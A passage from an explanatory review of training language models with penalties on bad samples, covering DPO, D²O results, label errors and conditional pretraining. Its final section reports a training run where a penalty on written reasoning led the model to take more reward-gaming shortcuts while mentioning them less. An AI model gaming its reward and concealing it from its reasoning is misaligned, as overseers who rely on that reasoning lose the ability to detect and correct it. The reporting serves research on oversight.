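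The pattern differed in on-policy reinforcement learning. With PPO and GRPO, the positive part moved the models towards their final responses throughout training, while the negative part opposed that movement. This fits the idea that penalties on fresh samples keep a model exploring. But the two parts changed roles in nearly the same way when DPO used freshly sampled pairs as when it used fixed pairs, so fresh data alone does not explain the difference.

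### Human labels on harmful responses only

Annotators often find it easier to recognise a harmful response than to write or choose a good one. Duan, Yi and colleagues (*Negating Negatives*, 2024) found that the preferred responses in safety datasets were only slightly less harmful than the rejected ones, and that some were toxic. Baheti and colleagues had also found unsafe preferred responses, and their method discarded those, but Duan and colleagues discarded all the preferred responses and kept the rejected ones.

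A penalty on the rejected responses alone doesn't tell the model what to do instead. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D²O), fills this gap with the model's own responses. For each prompt, the model writes 11 responses under various instructions, including instructions to behave morally. Let R be the ratio of a response's current probability to its probability under the original model. The loss for one rejected response is

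log(1 + exp(α · log R⁻ − β · average of log R⁺))

R⁻ is the ratio for the rejected response, and the average is over the model's own 11 responses. The loss has the same form as DPO's and also cannot fall below zero, but it compares the rejected response with this average instead of a single preferred response.

The researchers trained Alpaca, an early 7-billion-parameter assistant, on about 14,000 prompts from a safety dataset. Reward models scored harmfulness and helpfulness on scales without a fixed range, and GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with the original Alpaca's. Ties do not count as wins, so a win rate below 50% does not necessarily mean a model became worse.

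| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Wins over Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Imitation of human-preferred responses | −0.35 | −12.18 | 35.1% |
| Imitation of the model's own responses | −1.44 | −13.53 | 40.7% |
| Plain penalty on rejected responses | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| Bounded penalty on rejected responses | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
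| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO on rejected responses and the model's own | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |

Adding the rejected responses helped. Imitating the model's own responses reduced harmfulness to −1.44, and DPO with the same responses plus the rejected ones reduced it to −2.97. Imitation alone also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 38.6% to 27.0%, whereas DPO and D²O left it unchanged.

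The plain penalty was the least effective. Duan and colleagues describe this run as "catastrophic unlearning", but its scores, including its MMLU accuracy, are close to Alpaca's, so the training seems to have changed the model very little. The bounded penalty in the next row, negative preference optimization without a term for good responses, made the model less harmful but also less helpful.

D²O relies on more than negative samples. Humans labelled only harmful responses, but most of the improvement depended on the model already being able to write harmless ones when told to. Without the special instructions for writing the model's own responses, harmfulness fell only to 1.09 and the win rate was 21.8%.

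The number of the model's own responses also mattered. With few, the model became less harmful but much less helpful, and results were best with nine. Another experiment, on the newer model Phi-3-mini, added good responses that GPT-4o had checked. Harmfulness hardly changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, while helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78. The good samples mainly taught the model to be useful, since the harmful samples had already taught it what to avoid.

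### Wrong labels

A wrong label on a preference pair reverses the update, so training makes the good response less likely and the bad one more likely. D²O reduces this risk for the model's own responses by averaging over 11 of them, so a harmful one contributes only an eleventh of the average. But it does not average the rejected responses, so a harmless response that an annotator rejected by mistake receives the full penalty. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study such errors.

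Wrong labels also affect imitation, and on average they can be worse there. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, and good and bad responses are equally likely to be mislabelled.

| Training | Average weight of good responses | Average weight of bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of +1 and −1 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Weights of +1 and 0 | +0.9 | +0.1 |

When some labels are wrong, training with signed weights still lowers the probability of bad responses, because the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. Imitation trains the model to copy the few bad responses that were labeled good by mistake.

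The averages matter if the model generalises across similar responses, but a model that memorises individual responses learns the single label each one received. In that case, repeated training with a plain penalty pushes a mislabelled good response down without limit, whereas imitation gives a mislabelled bad response only a limited share of the probability. Signed training therefore tolerates scattered errors best when the data are varied and the model sees each response only a few times. If annotators consistently reject one kind of good response, such as cautious advice on a sensitive subject, the errors no longer cancel.

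### Learning from bad text without negative weights

A model can also learn from bad samples without any penalty. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi et al., 2023) compared several ways of doing this during pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. The models had 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The goal was to keep them from producing toxic text, personal information or, for models trained on Python code, violations of a style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line.

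Conditional training puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment and trains the model to imitate all of the text, including the markers. The user gets good text by starting the output with the "good" marker. The model learns the difference between good and bad text even though every weight is positive.

| Method | Treatment of bad text | Reduction in undesirable output | Effect on general ability |
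|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | drops documents with low average scores | best or second-best on every task | largest loss on two of the three tasks |
| Reward weighting | imitates it with a small positive weight | slight | significant loss |
| Unlikelihood | penalises every token in a bad segment | large for toxicity, slight for the others | varies by task |
| Conditional training | imitates it after a "bad" marker | best on two tasks, second-best on one | little loss, except in coding |

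Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score to 0.0011, from 0.0141 under ordinary pretraining. Reward weighting did poorly, probably because a small positive weight still trains the model to imitate bad text.

Unlikelihood was the only method with a penalty, and its results were the least consistent. Korbak and colleagues also had another language model search for prompts that would provoke bad output, and the models trained with unlikelihood were the most resistant for toxicity but the least resistant for personal information. The model that best resisted toxic prompts was also poor at predicting the last word of a passage, possibly because the penalty applied to every token in a toxic sentence, including ordinary words.

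Conditional training requires someone to choose the marker when the model generates text, and the model can still write what follows a "bad" marker. Even after training, all the models produced more undesirable text as the search for provoking prompts continued.

Using the scores from the start also worked better than correcting a model later. Conditional training throughout pretraining gave a score of 0.0013 for personal information (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for ordinary pretraining on the first half of the tokens followed by fine-tuning with the scores on the second half.

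### A penalty on written reasoning

A penalty can also fail to reduce the behavior it targets because it acts on what the scorer sees. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

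If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned fell slightly, from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who judged the run by the model's written reasoning would have thought shortcuts were becoming less common.

The model could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them, and the reward did not distinguish between the two. The failure was not caused by a loss that lacks a lower bound, because the penalty lowered the reward, and expected reward is bounded. A bounded or fading penalty would not have prevented it.

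In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the scorer, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The comparison covers only mentions, so it does not show that the penalty also caused the increase in shortcuts.
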